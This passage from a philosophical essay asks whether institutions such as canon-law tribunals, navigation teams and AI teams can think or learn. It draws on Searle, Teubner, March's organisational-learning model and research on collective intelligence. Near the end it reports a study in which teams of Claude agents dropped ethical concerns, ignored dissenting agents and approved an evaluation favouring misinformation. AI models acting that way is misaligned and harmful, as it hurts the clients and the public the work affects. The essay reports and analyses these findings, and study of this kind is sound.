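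### The Chinese room and the tribunal clerk

John Searle, whose account of we-intentions supports the individualists, argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that carrying out a program can never be enough for understanding:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese characters, and the book tells him, purely by the shapes of the characters, which ones to pass back.
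2. Without his knowing it, the sheets contain questions, and what he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's.
3. The man does everything that a computer running the same program would do.
4. He doesn't understand any Chinese.
5. So carrying out the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's Chinese room thought experiment can be set in a church tribunal, with a clerk who knows no Latin and has never heard of marriage. Following a manual, he looks for certain strings of letters in a petition and copies out decree 14 if he finds them. The manual is so good that his decrees are always legally correct. Decree 14 informs two people that they were never married, but the clerk issues it without knowing that he has informed anyone of anything.

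The most common answer is the systems reply, which says that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the sheets and his notes, and that this system understands Chinese, just as a person understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle responds by letting the man memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

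This response is weaker than it looks, because a process inside a person can have abilities that the person lacks. Suppose that a poor chess player memorised a strong chess program and worked out its moves in his head. The process would play very good chess, though he would lose badly if he chose the moves himself. Searle can answer that ability isn't understanding, and the argument then becomes a disagreement about functionalism. Searle thought that understanding depends on particular causal powers of brains, and Ned Block raised a similar worry about feeling by imagining a nation of people imitating a brain.

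Both sides agree that the rule book understands nothing, so the Chinese room settles nothing about codes that the earlier distinction left open. It is also of limited use for thinking about institutions. The clerk doesn't understand Chinese, so defenders of the systems reply have to look for understanding in the system as a whole. Tribunal officials, however, read Latin and know what a marriage is, so we can explain why their decrees make sense without supposing that the tribunal also understands them.

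### Law as a system of communications

In *How the Law Thinks*, the German legal theorist Teubner (1989) claims that law thinks independently of lawyers' minds. He criticises the anthropologist Mary Douglas for asking in *How Institutions Think* whether institutions can think, then falling back on the answer that individuals do the thinking under an institution's influence.

Teubner writes that "Law is communication and nothing but communication." He means that law consists of neither rules nor lawyers, so he is not claiming that a text thinks. He takes his framework from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom a communication combines an utterance, some information and an understanding of it. For example, a wife's advocate claims in a petition (the utterance) that her husband never consented to the marriage (the information), and the tribunal responds to it as a petition (the understanding).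 The response is another legal communication, and it leads to a reply from the husband, a hearing and a judgment, which a later advocate may cite. Luhmann and Teubner call such a network autopoietic, or self-producing, because it produces new communications from its earlier ones. This process requires lawyers' thoughts but does not include them.

Canon 1608 requires a judge to be morally certain before he gives sentence, and to draw this certainty from the record of the case. If the judge overheard the husband at dinner admitting that he had never meant to stay married, he could not rely on it. In this respect, the facts about the couple that count in law are separate from what the judge knows about them.

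Teubner goes further and holds that the law has no access to the outside world. On his account, legal communication produces the people the law deals with, as "role-bundles", and their intentions too. Canon 1101 partly supports him, since it presumes that what spouses intended matches the words they spoke at the wedding. But the same canon makes the marriage invalid if either spouse deliberately excluded marriage itself, whatever that spouse said at the wedding. Under canon 1643, judgments about a person's status are never finally settled, so new evidence can reopen them. Church lawyers evidently accept that facts about a couple can show a ruling to be wrong. Teubner could reply that these "facts" are also legal constructions, and he denies that the law simply invents them. But it is then difficult to see how he would distinguish a tribunal that is mistaken about a couple from one that is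 right.

Teubner reports that an American law professor responded to Luhmann by quoting Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". He answers that ordinary language is too limited for the new theory, but the overheard admission suggests that it isn't. To Brown's contrast between inert rules and living people, Teubner adds a continuing process in which each decision depends on earlier ones. He gives less reason to call this process thinking. It handles information selectively, but so do markets and postal systems, and Teubner holds that organisations cannot act collectively until they describe themselves as actors.

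### When changing a rule is learning

Learning requires more than a change in the rules. A printer's error may alter a canon, or a government may force a church to drop one, without anybody having learned from experience. Levitt and March (1988) write in *Organizational Learning* that organisations learn by "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". By this definition, somebody has to draw a conclusion from what happened, the rule has to change because of that conclusion, and people have to act differently as a result.

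An organisation can also draw false conclusions. Levitt and March describe "superstitious learning", in which a lesson feels compelling but wrongly connects actions to results. In very good times almost any policy is followed by success, so an organisation becomes attached to whatever it was doing. They also note that new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did, and this may apply when a pope explains what was wrong with an earlier law.

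Research on aircraft factories challenges Simon's view that all learning takes place inside individual heads. Studies from the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labour cost of each airframe fell steadily as a factory built more of them. The *n*th airframe cost about *C* × *n*⁻ᵃ, where *C* is the cost of the first and *a* is a constant. If *a* is 0.32, the cost falls by a fifth whenever total output doubles, so if the first airframe costs 100, the second costs 80 and the fourth costs 64. Levitt and March report that in most studies of such curves, a factory's total past production mattered more than the growing experience of its individual workers. Some of the improvement was presumably in the layout, tools and routines. People had to devise these, but a new worker could benefit from them without knowing what had gone wrong before, a point Levitt and March make about routines.

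Rules that are hard to change may still be useful. *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI* (Boer and Sileno, 2018) cites the economist Ronald Heiner's argument that when problems are much too hard, we generally do better by following simple rules than by trying to find the best answer each time. Good chess players, for example, begin with standard openings and become more inventive later in the game.

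### A model of a code that learns

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, built a computer model of an organisation whose members learn from its code while the code learns from them. It has the following parts:

- *Reality* is a list of *m* facts, each with the value 1 or −1.
- Each of *n* *members* has a belief about every fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. These beliefs start out random.
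- The *code* also has a value for every fact. It starts with 0 everywhere.
- In each period, if the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability *p*₁. This is the rate of socialisation.
- The code learns only from members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, the chance that it nevertheless stays the same is (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ. Here *p*₂ is the code's rate of learning, and *k* is the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

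A small example shows how this works. Suppose that a code and four officials have views on five questions, some way into a run, and that the right answer is always 1:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Aldo | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Bruno | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Carla | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Dino | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

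Aldo, Bruno and Carla each have more right answers than the code, so it learns from them and not from Dino. Let *p*₂ be 0.5. All three disagree with the code on question 2, so *k* is 3 and the code has only a 0.5³, or 12.5%, chance of staying wrong. On question 3, two disagree with it and one agrees, so *k* is 1 and the code has an even chance of being corrected. It also has an even chance of changing to the wrong answer on question 4, where Aldo and Bruno are wrong. On the other two questions, most of the three agree with the code, so its answers stay the same. On average, the code will go from 2 right answers to 2.875. It has a 22% chance of reaching 4, more than any of the officials had.

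Meanwhile, the officials learn from the code, including its errors. Only Aldo and Carla have the right answer to question 3. If both adopt the code's wrong answer before the code is corrected, the right answer is lost for good. The probability of this happening in a single round is 0.5 × *p*₁², which is about 40% when *p*₁ is 0.9 and 0.5% when *p*₁ is 0.1.

This explains the model's main result. March ran it eighty times for each setting, with thirty facts and fifty members, and the organisation knew most in the end when the code learned quickly from members who were slow to conform. Fast learners gain from having slow learners around them, but slow learners do not gain from the fast ones. He then let 2% of the facts change in each period. Without new members, everyone came to agree, and the code's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Replacing about a tenth of the members in each period prevented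 this because the recruits, though they knew less than the people they replaced, had different opinions.

If seminaries and faculties of canon law train people to think in line with the Code, the Vatican resembles the organizations in March's model whose members conform quickly. March found that a code in such an organization does better if it learns slowly, though not as well as it would with more independent members. Thinking in centuries might therefore be a sensible second-best option for the Vatican. The model also suggests that new officials will help the Vatican less if it chooses them because they already agree with its law.

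In March's model, neither the members nor the code ever observe reality, and the computer identifies the better-informed members by comparing everyone's beliefs with the right answers. This is hard to match in practice because no institution has a list of right answers, and many judge members by rank instead.

A later restatement, *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, calls the code the "brain" of the organisation, while placing its knowledge in databases, rules and operating procedures. A shared notebook seems a better comparison, since the code in the simulation is a list of thirty numbers that March's program alters. The learner is the whole arrangement, in which members and code influence each other.

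### A century of rules at Stanford

March later studied real rules with Schulz and Zhou. For *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), they searched Stanford University's archives and coded its rules on subjects such as student conduct, tenure and purchasing. Vakkuri's Finnish review of the book, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (2002), describes the findings, which cover 1891 to 1987.

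New administrative rules tended to follow problems that people in the university noticed and took seriously, such as falling public funding or rising student numbers. Academic rules depended less on such problems. Later revisions were mostly small. The more often a rule had changed, the more likely it was to change again, and related rules tended to change at around the same time, apparently because officials were already paying attention to the subject. The university's growth had no direct effect on the number of rules, but people wrote and revised fewer rules the longer one general system of rule-making had lasted, since they thought their own rules sensible.

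Schulz (1998) found that a large American research university produced new rules more slowly as its stock of rules grew. He attributes this to people increasingly applying old rules to new problems, which leaves them with less experience of new situations and so inhibits learning. Other organisations are less stable. Osadchiy (2011), in *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, cites a study of a German bank that changed its 246 personnel rules about 655 times in eighteen years.

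The 1917 Code of Canon Law seems to fit what Schulz describes. A commission in Rome kept issuing new interpretations of the Code, but Valdrini writes that these could not close the gap between the law and the life of Catholic communities. Missionaries asked questions the Code did not cover. In 1959 John XXIII announced a complete revision, which took more than twenty years.

Written rules thus preserve some lessons and make others harder to learn. Vakkuri reports that March, Schulz and Zhou consider rules a limited way to learn, partly because people misread the history behind them. Someone who doesn't know that history may be unable to tell whether an odd rule prevents a disaster or only records a past one.

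### Who learned from the 2021 penal law

The revised penal book of 2021, which followed years of consultation with bishops and canon lawyers, is a good test because the change in the text is clear. Under the 1983 version of canon 1341, a bishop was to begin a penal process only after he had found that correction and pastoral care could not repair the scandal, restore justice and reform the offender. Under the new version he must begin one when he sees that these methods will not be enough, so a bishop who does nothing can no longer say that the canon only restricts him. The revision also moved the sexual abuse of minors from a chapter on the special obligations of clergy to one on offences against human life, dignity and liberty.

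Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger had seen the problem long before. In February 1988 he wrote to the body that interpreted the Code and asked for a faster way to punish priests guilty of grave and scandalous conduct, according to a 2010 account by Juan Ignacio Arrieta, then secretary of the Vatican department for legislative texts. The reply stressed the rights of the accused and suggested that bishops should make better use of the powers they had. In 2007 Ratzinger, by then Pope Benedict XVI, ordered the revision.

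In March's terms, Ratzinger was a well-informed member who did not conform, and the code took thirty-three years to learn from him. But the mechanism was not the one in March's model. The law began to change when Ratzinger gained the power to change it, without anyone having compared his opinions with the right answers and found that he knew best. A cardinal with worse ideas could have become pope instead. The Stanford findings fit this case better, because a public scandal directed attention to one part of the law, and popes issued or revised rules on abuse in 2001, 2010, 2019, 2021 and 2023.

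The Code itself did not learn anything, because it is a text that people rewrote. Ratzinger learned, and so did many of the bishops, victims and lawyers whose experience shaped the revision. But someone who holds that only individuals learn would have some trouble explaining the conduct of a bishop who takes office in 2030. He may know nothing about the 1988 letter or the consultation, and he may never have dealt with an accusation. He reads canon 1341 and starts a process that his predecessor would have put off. He has learned what the law is, but his conduct also reflects a lesson that other people drew from events he did not witness.

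It therefore seems reasonable to say that an institution can learn, in the sense that experience changes how it will behave, and that a code is one of the places where it stores what it has learned. We needn't say that the code itself learns, just as we don't say that the connections between a person's brain cells learn, although memories depend on them. Whether the Holy See has learned this lesson depends on what bishops do. If they continue to put off penal cases, it will have learned very little, even though the law has improved.

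### Codes that machines execute

A machine can carry out some laws. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London translated much of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under one provision, a person is a British citizen if she was born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and one of her parents was then a citizen or settled there. The program represents this provision as a conclusion followed by a list of conditions. To determine whether Maria is a citizen, the computer looks for a rule with that conclusion and checks each condition, which may require checking further rules about her parents. When no rule is left to try, it prompts the user for the answer.

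In one way this answers the Tortoise, since the computer goes from the premises to the conclusion without being given another premise. Kant's problem remains, because the Act also uses expressions such as "good character", and when the program reaches one of them the user has to judge whether it applies to the applicant and type in the answer. The program cannot learn either, because it applies the same rules until a programmer changes them.

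In *Artificially Intelligent Law*, the American legal scholar Solum (2019) considers what a law that could think or learn would be like. He uses the term "artificially intelligent law" only for a system that can generate legal norms, apply them, and use deep learning to modify them based on their effects. His example is an imaginary traffic authority for a badly jammed junction in Shanghai. It writes the traffic code, identifies offenders by electronic surveillance, fines them and removes their cars with cranes. It also varies the rules at random to find out what works, and within two years the traffic flows smoothly. By then an ordinary stop sign has come to mean a fine of 2,000 yuan and a flashing one a fine of 5,000, and the system has invented words for kinds of bad driving that had no name.

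If such a system existed, "the rules are modified, so the system learns" would be true of it even if no officials were learning. The running system would be learning, while the traffic code it kept rewriting would still only be a text. Solum called this science fiction in 2019. Language models can now draft a rule and apply it to a case described to them, so the idea is less remote than it was.

Solum also considers whether such a law could provide equity, Aristotle's term for departing from a general rule when it would be unfair in the case at hand. He thinks a rule-based program might well be too rigid, but a system using deep learning might do as well as human regulators, "which may not be so great". Canon law relies heavily on equity, as Valdrini notes, and it lets the authorities dispense people from some laws in particular cases. A program could easily store a list of permitted exceptions,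 but recognising that a new case deserves an unlisted exception takes judgement.

### Constitutions for AI models

AI companies now write documents that require a machine to use judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but it mostly explains reasons and leaves the model to weigh them. Where it is unclear, Claude is to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, based on its text, Anthropic's explanations and the company's broader intentions. This rule closely resembles canon 17, which refers to context, purpose and the mind of the legislator.

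OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept some firm boundaries but dropped much of its detailed advice on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

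The same regress applies to these documents. A model that is supposed to minimise harm has to recognise harm, and a longer definition would add more words to interpret. For people the regress ends in training and shared practice, and for a language model it ends in whatever tendencies its training has produced. Whether these tendencies amount to judgement in Kant's sense is disputed, but they also determine how rules are applied to particular cases, and they can be good or bad, as judgement can.

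A tribunal judge looks up a canon when a case arises, whereas Anthropic uses its constitution largely in training. For example, it has Claude generate training material from the document, so that later models tend to follow it even when the text is not in their input. In this respect, the training resembles a seminary education. Editing the document therefore does not change a model already in use unless the developer trains it again or puts the new text into its input.

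### Model weights and a book on a shelf

Stored weights resemble a legal code on a shelf in one respect. They are a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer loads it and begins to calculate. If Brown means this file when he says that code is not alive, his remark is as hard to dispute as the one he makes about canon law.

But a language model's file of weights and the printed Code contribute very different things when they are used. The Code's reader supplies nearly all the necessary skill. He has to be able to read the Latin or a translation, understand what a promise or a parish is, and tell a serious case from a trivial one. The processor that runs a language model supplies almost none of this skill, since it multiplies and adds just as it would for a weather forecast. Nearly all of the model's ability to discuss a canon, notice an ambiguity or suggest an exception comes from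 the weights. They are therefore less like the Code than like a record of what training has left in a canon lawyer's brain, if anyone could make such a record and run it.

People can also read the Code, so they can point to canon 1341 and show a bishop that he has broken it. Researchers can find some of what a model represents by studying its weights and internal activity, but nobody can read off a list of the norms it follows. Solum warns that legal norms hidden inside a deep-learning system would be the equivalent of secret laws. Publishing a constitution only partly meets this concern, because people can read what the developer wanted but still have to observe the model to find out what it learned.

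A model's weights do not change in ordinary use. The model may apply a correction for the rest of a conversation, but the next conversation starts without it unless some software saves it. To teach the model something lasting, people usually have to collect examples, train a new version and release it. Until then, the model is like a tribunal whose judges discuss each case intelligently and then forget it, while the next edition of their law is being written.

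## Whether a group can think what none of its members thinks

An institution can act on a lesson that nobody who now works there learned from experience. A stronger claim is that an institution can work out something that none of its members has worked out. In the discursive dilemma, a court can hold a view that most of its judges reject, but that view follows from their votes by a simple calculation. Psychologists and anthropologists have looked for more impressive cases, in which groups solve problems or remember things in ways their members could not manage separately.

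To count as group-level thinking, something has to be a cognitive result, such as an answer, a memory or a plan. It also has to depend on how the group is organised, so that we could not predict it from what the members can do on their own. The philosopher William Wimsatt suggested testing for this kind of dependence by asking what happens when the parts are rearranged or swapped. A sack of potatoes weighs the same if we rearrange the potatoes or swap one for another of equal weight, but a radio with rearranged parts will probably not play. If ten clerks each check a hundred baptismal records a day, they check a thousand between them wherever they sit, so their output, like the weight of the sack, does not depend on how they are arranged.

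A radio passes this test, but it doesn't think. To have a mind, a group would also need states of its own that represent how things are and guide what it does. Much of the evidence shows that organisation matters, but a further argument is needed to show that a group has a mind.

### Finding a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins made the best-known study of a group doing cognitive work. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) he describes the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier that he calls the *Palau*. Near land, the team works out the ship's position every few minutes:

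1. A recorder in the pilothouse tells two bearing takers by telephone which landmarks to sight, and when.
2. Each bearing taker stands on one side of the ship and points a telescopic sight at a landmark. A compass scale in the sight shows the landmark's direction, say 42°.
3. He reports the number by telephone, and the recorder writes it in a log.
4. The plotter sets a one-armed protractor to 42°, lines it up with the landmark on the chart and draws a line. The ship must be somewhere on this line.
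5. Lines from three landmarks should meet at a point. In practice they usually form a small triangle, and the plotter takes the ship to be there.
6. He estimates where the ship will be at the next fix, and the team chooses landmarks that will be visible from there.

Hutchins regards this as a computation that people and instruments carry out together. The same information is first the angle of a telescope, then a spoken number, a written number, the angle of a protractor and finally a pencil line. The bearing taker doesn't need to understand the chart, and the plotter doesn't need to see the lighthouse.

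The tools also make the remaining mental work easier. To find the ship's speed in knots, the plotter can measure how many yards it has travelled in three minutes and drop the last two digits, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. This works because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, but the plotter can use the rule without knowing that.

However, an individual member can also know the ship's position. The plotter knows it as soon as he has drawn the lines, and in the open sea, where there is more time, one sailor can do the whole job. Dividing the work among the crew mainly makes it fast enough for a harbour.

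A stronger case arose by accident when the *Palau* lost steam power while entering harbour with Hutchins aboard, and its gyrocompass failed. The bearing takers could then measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To get a true bearing, the team had to add the magnetic compass heading and two corrections, one for the ship's own magnetism and one for the difference between magnetic and true north. If a landmark is 100° from the bow, the compass reads 200° and the corrections are 3° and 14°, the true bearing is 317°. Doing this separately for three landmarks takes nine additions, but it takes only five if somebody first adds the heading and corrections to get 217°, then adds that to each of the three angles.

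At first the plotter and the recorder added the numbers in varying orders and made mistakes. Over a few dozen bearings they settled into an efficient order and a stable division of the work without anyone planning it. Each man adjusted to what the other gave him. Hutchins concludes that the team found the solution before any of its members did.

This seems to be a case of a group arriving at a method that none of its members had thought of, but I would call it an effect of organisation, not evidence of a mind. People crossing a field can gradually wear an efficient path that nobody planned, and we don't conclude that they jointly know the route. To show that the *Palau*'s team knew its new method, we would need evidence that the team somehow represented the method and used that representation to decide what to do.

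Organisation can also make groups think worse. Hutchins simulated groups of people who each tended to interpret new evidence to fit what they already believed, and varied only how much they communicated. When everyone communicated heavily from the start, the group could become more stubborn than its members would have been alone.

### Remembering who knows what

In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that couples and teams have a "transactive memory", in which each person remembers some things and also who knows the rest. For many purposes, an official in the Curia doesn't need to know about Ethiopian marriage customs as long as they know which colleague to ask.

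Wegner, Erber and Raymond tested the idea in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991), with 118 people who had been dating their partners for at least three months. Some worked with their own partner and others with a stranger. Each pair studied a list of items without talking, and then each person recalled the items alone. Couples together remembered more than pairs of strangers, presumably because each partner could guess what the other would attend to. But when the experimenters told each person which categories to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers. The assigned division of labour apparently clashed with the one they already had.

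Training experiments come close to Wimsatt's test of swapping the parts. In 1995 Liang, Moreland and Argote had groups of three students assemble radios. A week later, groups whose members had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained alone. In a later experiment, Moreland and colleagues trained people in groups and then moved them into new ones, and the advantage disappeared. The people had kept their individual skills, so the advantage must have depended on whom they were working with.

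These results are good evidence that a group's memory depends on its organisation. They are weaker evidence that the group itself has a memory, because the knowledge of who knows what is in the members' heads. For example, a woman who knows that her husband remembers birthdays has an ordinary belief about him. Remembering together can also reduce recall, as Weldon and Bellinger found in 1997. Three people who recalled material together remembered less than three people who recalled it separately and had their answers pooled. One common explanation is that hearing what others remember interrupts the way each person searches their own memory.

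### Whether individual minds and tools are enough

The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that individual minds and their tools explain all of this. His papers on the subject include *Minding One's Cognitive Systems* (2005) and *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds* (2011). On the *Palau*, the bearing taker saw the lighthouse and read a number, the recorder heard it and wrote it down, and the plotter knew how to turn it into a line. By Rupert's argument, adding that the *team* believed the ship was near the lighthouse would redescribe what happened without explaining anything further.

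Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone reply in *Recognizing Group Cognition* (2010), using Wimsatt's idea to argue that a group's cognitive abilities can depend on its organisation without being mysterious. An experiment Goldstone ran with Mason and Jones shows how the same kinds of people can do better or worse depending on who can see whose guesses. People guessed numbers between 0 and 100, received points for each guess, and saw the guesses and scores of the people they were connected to. If the points rose steadily towards a single best number, groups did well when everyone could see everyone else. If there were several good numbers but only one best one, groups could do better with fewer connections, because the members did not all rush to copy the first good guess.

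Rupert can accept these findings, since a description of individuals can include who is talking to whom. Theiner and colleagues therefore need another premise. They suggest that a group is carrying out a cognitive process if it does something we would call cognitive had it happened inside one person's head. This adapts an argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who held that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's memory.

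Rupert had already objected to the notebook argument because human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack. For example, learning to associate one pair of words interferes with learning a new partner for the first word. Wegner's couples showed something similar, since their old division of labour apparently interfered with the new one. This makes a couple's memory more like a person's than a notebook is. But each partner's own habits could explain the interference, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

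Even if Theiner and colleagues are right about cognitive processes, it doesn't follow that the group has a mind. The part of a person's brain that detects edges carries out a cognitive process, but nobody thinks it has beliefs about the room.

Bryce Huebner's reply in *Macrocognition* (2014) is a bigger problem for Rupert. Huebner argues that individual minds also consist of many specialised systems that pass information to one another. We could describe how a sailor's visual system detects a lighthouse, how another system recognises it and how a third produces the word "lighthouse". If describing what each member does made the team's belief unnecessary, describing what each of these systems does would seem to make the sailor's belief unnecessary too. Rupert can answer that the systems in a person's head work together on nearly everything the person does, for a whole lifetime, whereas the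 navigation team works together on one job and then stops. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, and some institutions are much more integrated than the *Palau*'s team.

Huebner does not think that every successful group has a mind. He advises against attributing one to a group if it only carries out the intentions of a few powerful people, if its behaviour results from members following simple rules, or if it can do nothing more sophisticated than its members can. By these standards, the *Palau* is a doubtful case, because the Navy designed its normal routine and the emergency method grew out of small adjustments. The Curia is also doubtful when it only carries out a pope's wishes. The Roman Rota is a better candidate, because its panels build on a body of decisions that no single pope or judge produced.

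### The collective-intelligence factor

If Rupert is right that a mind has to work as a unit on many tasks, it matters whether groups have general abilities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups.

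The researchers assigned 699 people at random to groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks and designed a building. In both studies, groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second. The next largest accounted for 18% and 20%.

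These percentages are less impressive than they sound. The first study's factor came from five tasks. If the scores on them had been unrelated, each factor would have accounted for 20% of the variation. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and if every pair had exactly this correlation, the largest factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5, or about 42%. So a fairly weak tendency to do well across tasks is enough to produce the first study's result.

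The factor predicted how well groups played checkers (a correlation of 0.52), but their members' average intelligence did not reliably do so (0.18). Groups also scored higher on the factor if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women scored higher too, largely because the women did better on the test of reading emotions. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* warns that many people score near the top of that test, so it may not distinguish well between them.

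Later work has both supported and challenged these findings. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, which was predicted better by the way a group collaborated than by its members' individual skill. But Woolley was one of the researchers, and a literature review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), found that all attempts to reproduce the factor by Woolley and affiliated researchers had succeeded, while all independent attempts had failed at least in part.

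Rowe and colleagues also estimated how well the factor predicts a group's performance on a separate task. Across 857 groups the correlation was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance. The members' average intelligence predicted performance even less well, with a correlation of 0.06 across 366 groups, but earlier reviews of a wider range of studies had found a correlation of 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably.

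Researchers disagree about the factor. Rowe and colleagues report that Bates and Gupta explained it by the members' own intelligence, and that Credé and Howardson re-analysed six samples and denied that one factor could explain much of the variation across a wide range of tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied to that criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). Barlow and Dennis did not find the factor in 86 groups working online, but *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, by Woolley's team, reports a first factor that explained 41% of the variation in groups that communicated only by text.

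In *High-performing teams*, a small independent test with 85 students, Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors fitted their results better than one. They found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, reading emotions or the share of women. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) now favour a hierarchy with three parts (collective memory, attention and reasoning). Their data come from 22 studies, with the same numbers of people and groups as in the 2021 analysis.

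Even a well-established factor would not show that groups have minds. Cars that accelerate well may also tend to brake well, because expensive cars have better parts. We could extract a general factor of car quality from this without thinking that cars have minds. A group factor would help answer Rupert if it showed that groups have stable abilities that their members' abilities do not explain. The present evidence makes this plausible for some groups and tasks, but most of the groups studied worked together only briefly, so we can infer little from it about an institution that has lasted for centuries.

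### Teams of AI models

AI teams make some of these questions easier to test, because an experimenter can give every role to a copy of the same model. If the team then behaves differently from one copy working alone, the difference cannot come from an unusually talented or dishonest member. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run mostly with Anthropic's Claude models.

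In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy made up of agents such as a research director, a cost analyst and a web-search intern exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. The requests were based on cases in which American regulators had acted against companies, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a software job among several coding agents. One team had to build a news recommendation program that maximised views, using data in which false stories tended to attract more readers. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

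A separate model graded each proposal for its business value and for how well it followed principles from the constitution Anthropic had published for Claude. The researchers call the second kind of score an ethics score, but do not claim that it measures ethics in general. For the software, they measured views, costs, false articles and missed cases of sepsis directly.

On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than a single agent using the same model. On the consultancy tasks, the single agents' ethics scores were 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused more often, which earned them perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters, who did not know how each proposal was produced, saw the same pattern in a sample of 74. On a scale from 0 to 1, they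 gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and offer two explanations. When a manager split up a task, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections mostly stopped considering ethics, while an agent working alone saw the whole problem. Agents who raised concerns often had no effect. Other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software team, an agent proposed to evaluate the news program in a way that favoured misinformation, and a second agent approved this although it had written a more balanced algorithm.

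The gap depended heavily on the model. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were than the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings and did not change in the third. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. Within the Claude consultancy, the researchers tried 90 organisations that differed in size, roles and lines of communication, but these differences mattered much less than whether there was a team at all.

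This is clear evidence that organisation can change the result when the members are copies of one model. Some of the improvement on business goals may come from the extra work that several agents do, but that wouldn't explain why concerns disappeared on the way to the final proposal. The result is not good evidence for a group mind, because the researchers explain what went wrong by pointing to particular agents, what they were asked to do and which messages they ignored. This is the kind of explanation Rupert recommends. The consultancy failed to take account of what some of its members had thought of, much as letters about McCarrick sat in the Vatican's archives.

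AI teams can also make poor use of what their members know. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models performed between 6.3% and 41.1% worse than their best member, even when the experimenters told them who the expert was. The teams needed to give the expert's answer more weight, but the models tended to compromise between everyone's views, and larger teams did this more. Compromising did, however, make the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead.

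Copying a model also removes some of the benefit of having several members. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If the five are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) makes a similar point about shared errors and adds that agents lose information when they pass work to one another in summaries. Liu therefore considers AI teams only partly comparable to human organisations, whose members have loyalties, reputations and responsibilities of their own.

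Without such ties, an AI team might be more of a unit than a human office is. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, consider a team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer that exist only to write code together. Because none of them has a separate objective, they say, the system itself is "the minimal unit of independent action". This is a reasonable argument for calling the team one agent. The team has a goal, and its plans and files represent the state of the work and guide what it does next. But a single model working in a loop can meet the same conditions, so the team would be an agent for the same reasons as that model, not because its members had produced a new kind of thought. The agents that objected in the consultancy also suggest that members of such teams sometimes have aims that can conflict with the task.

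### Debate inside one model

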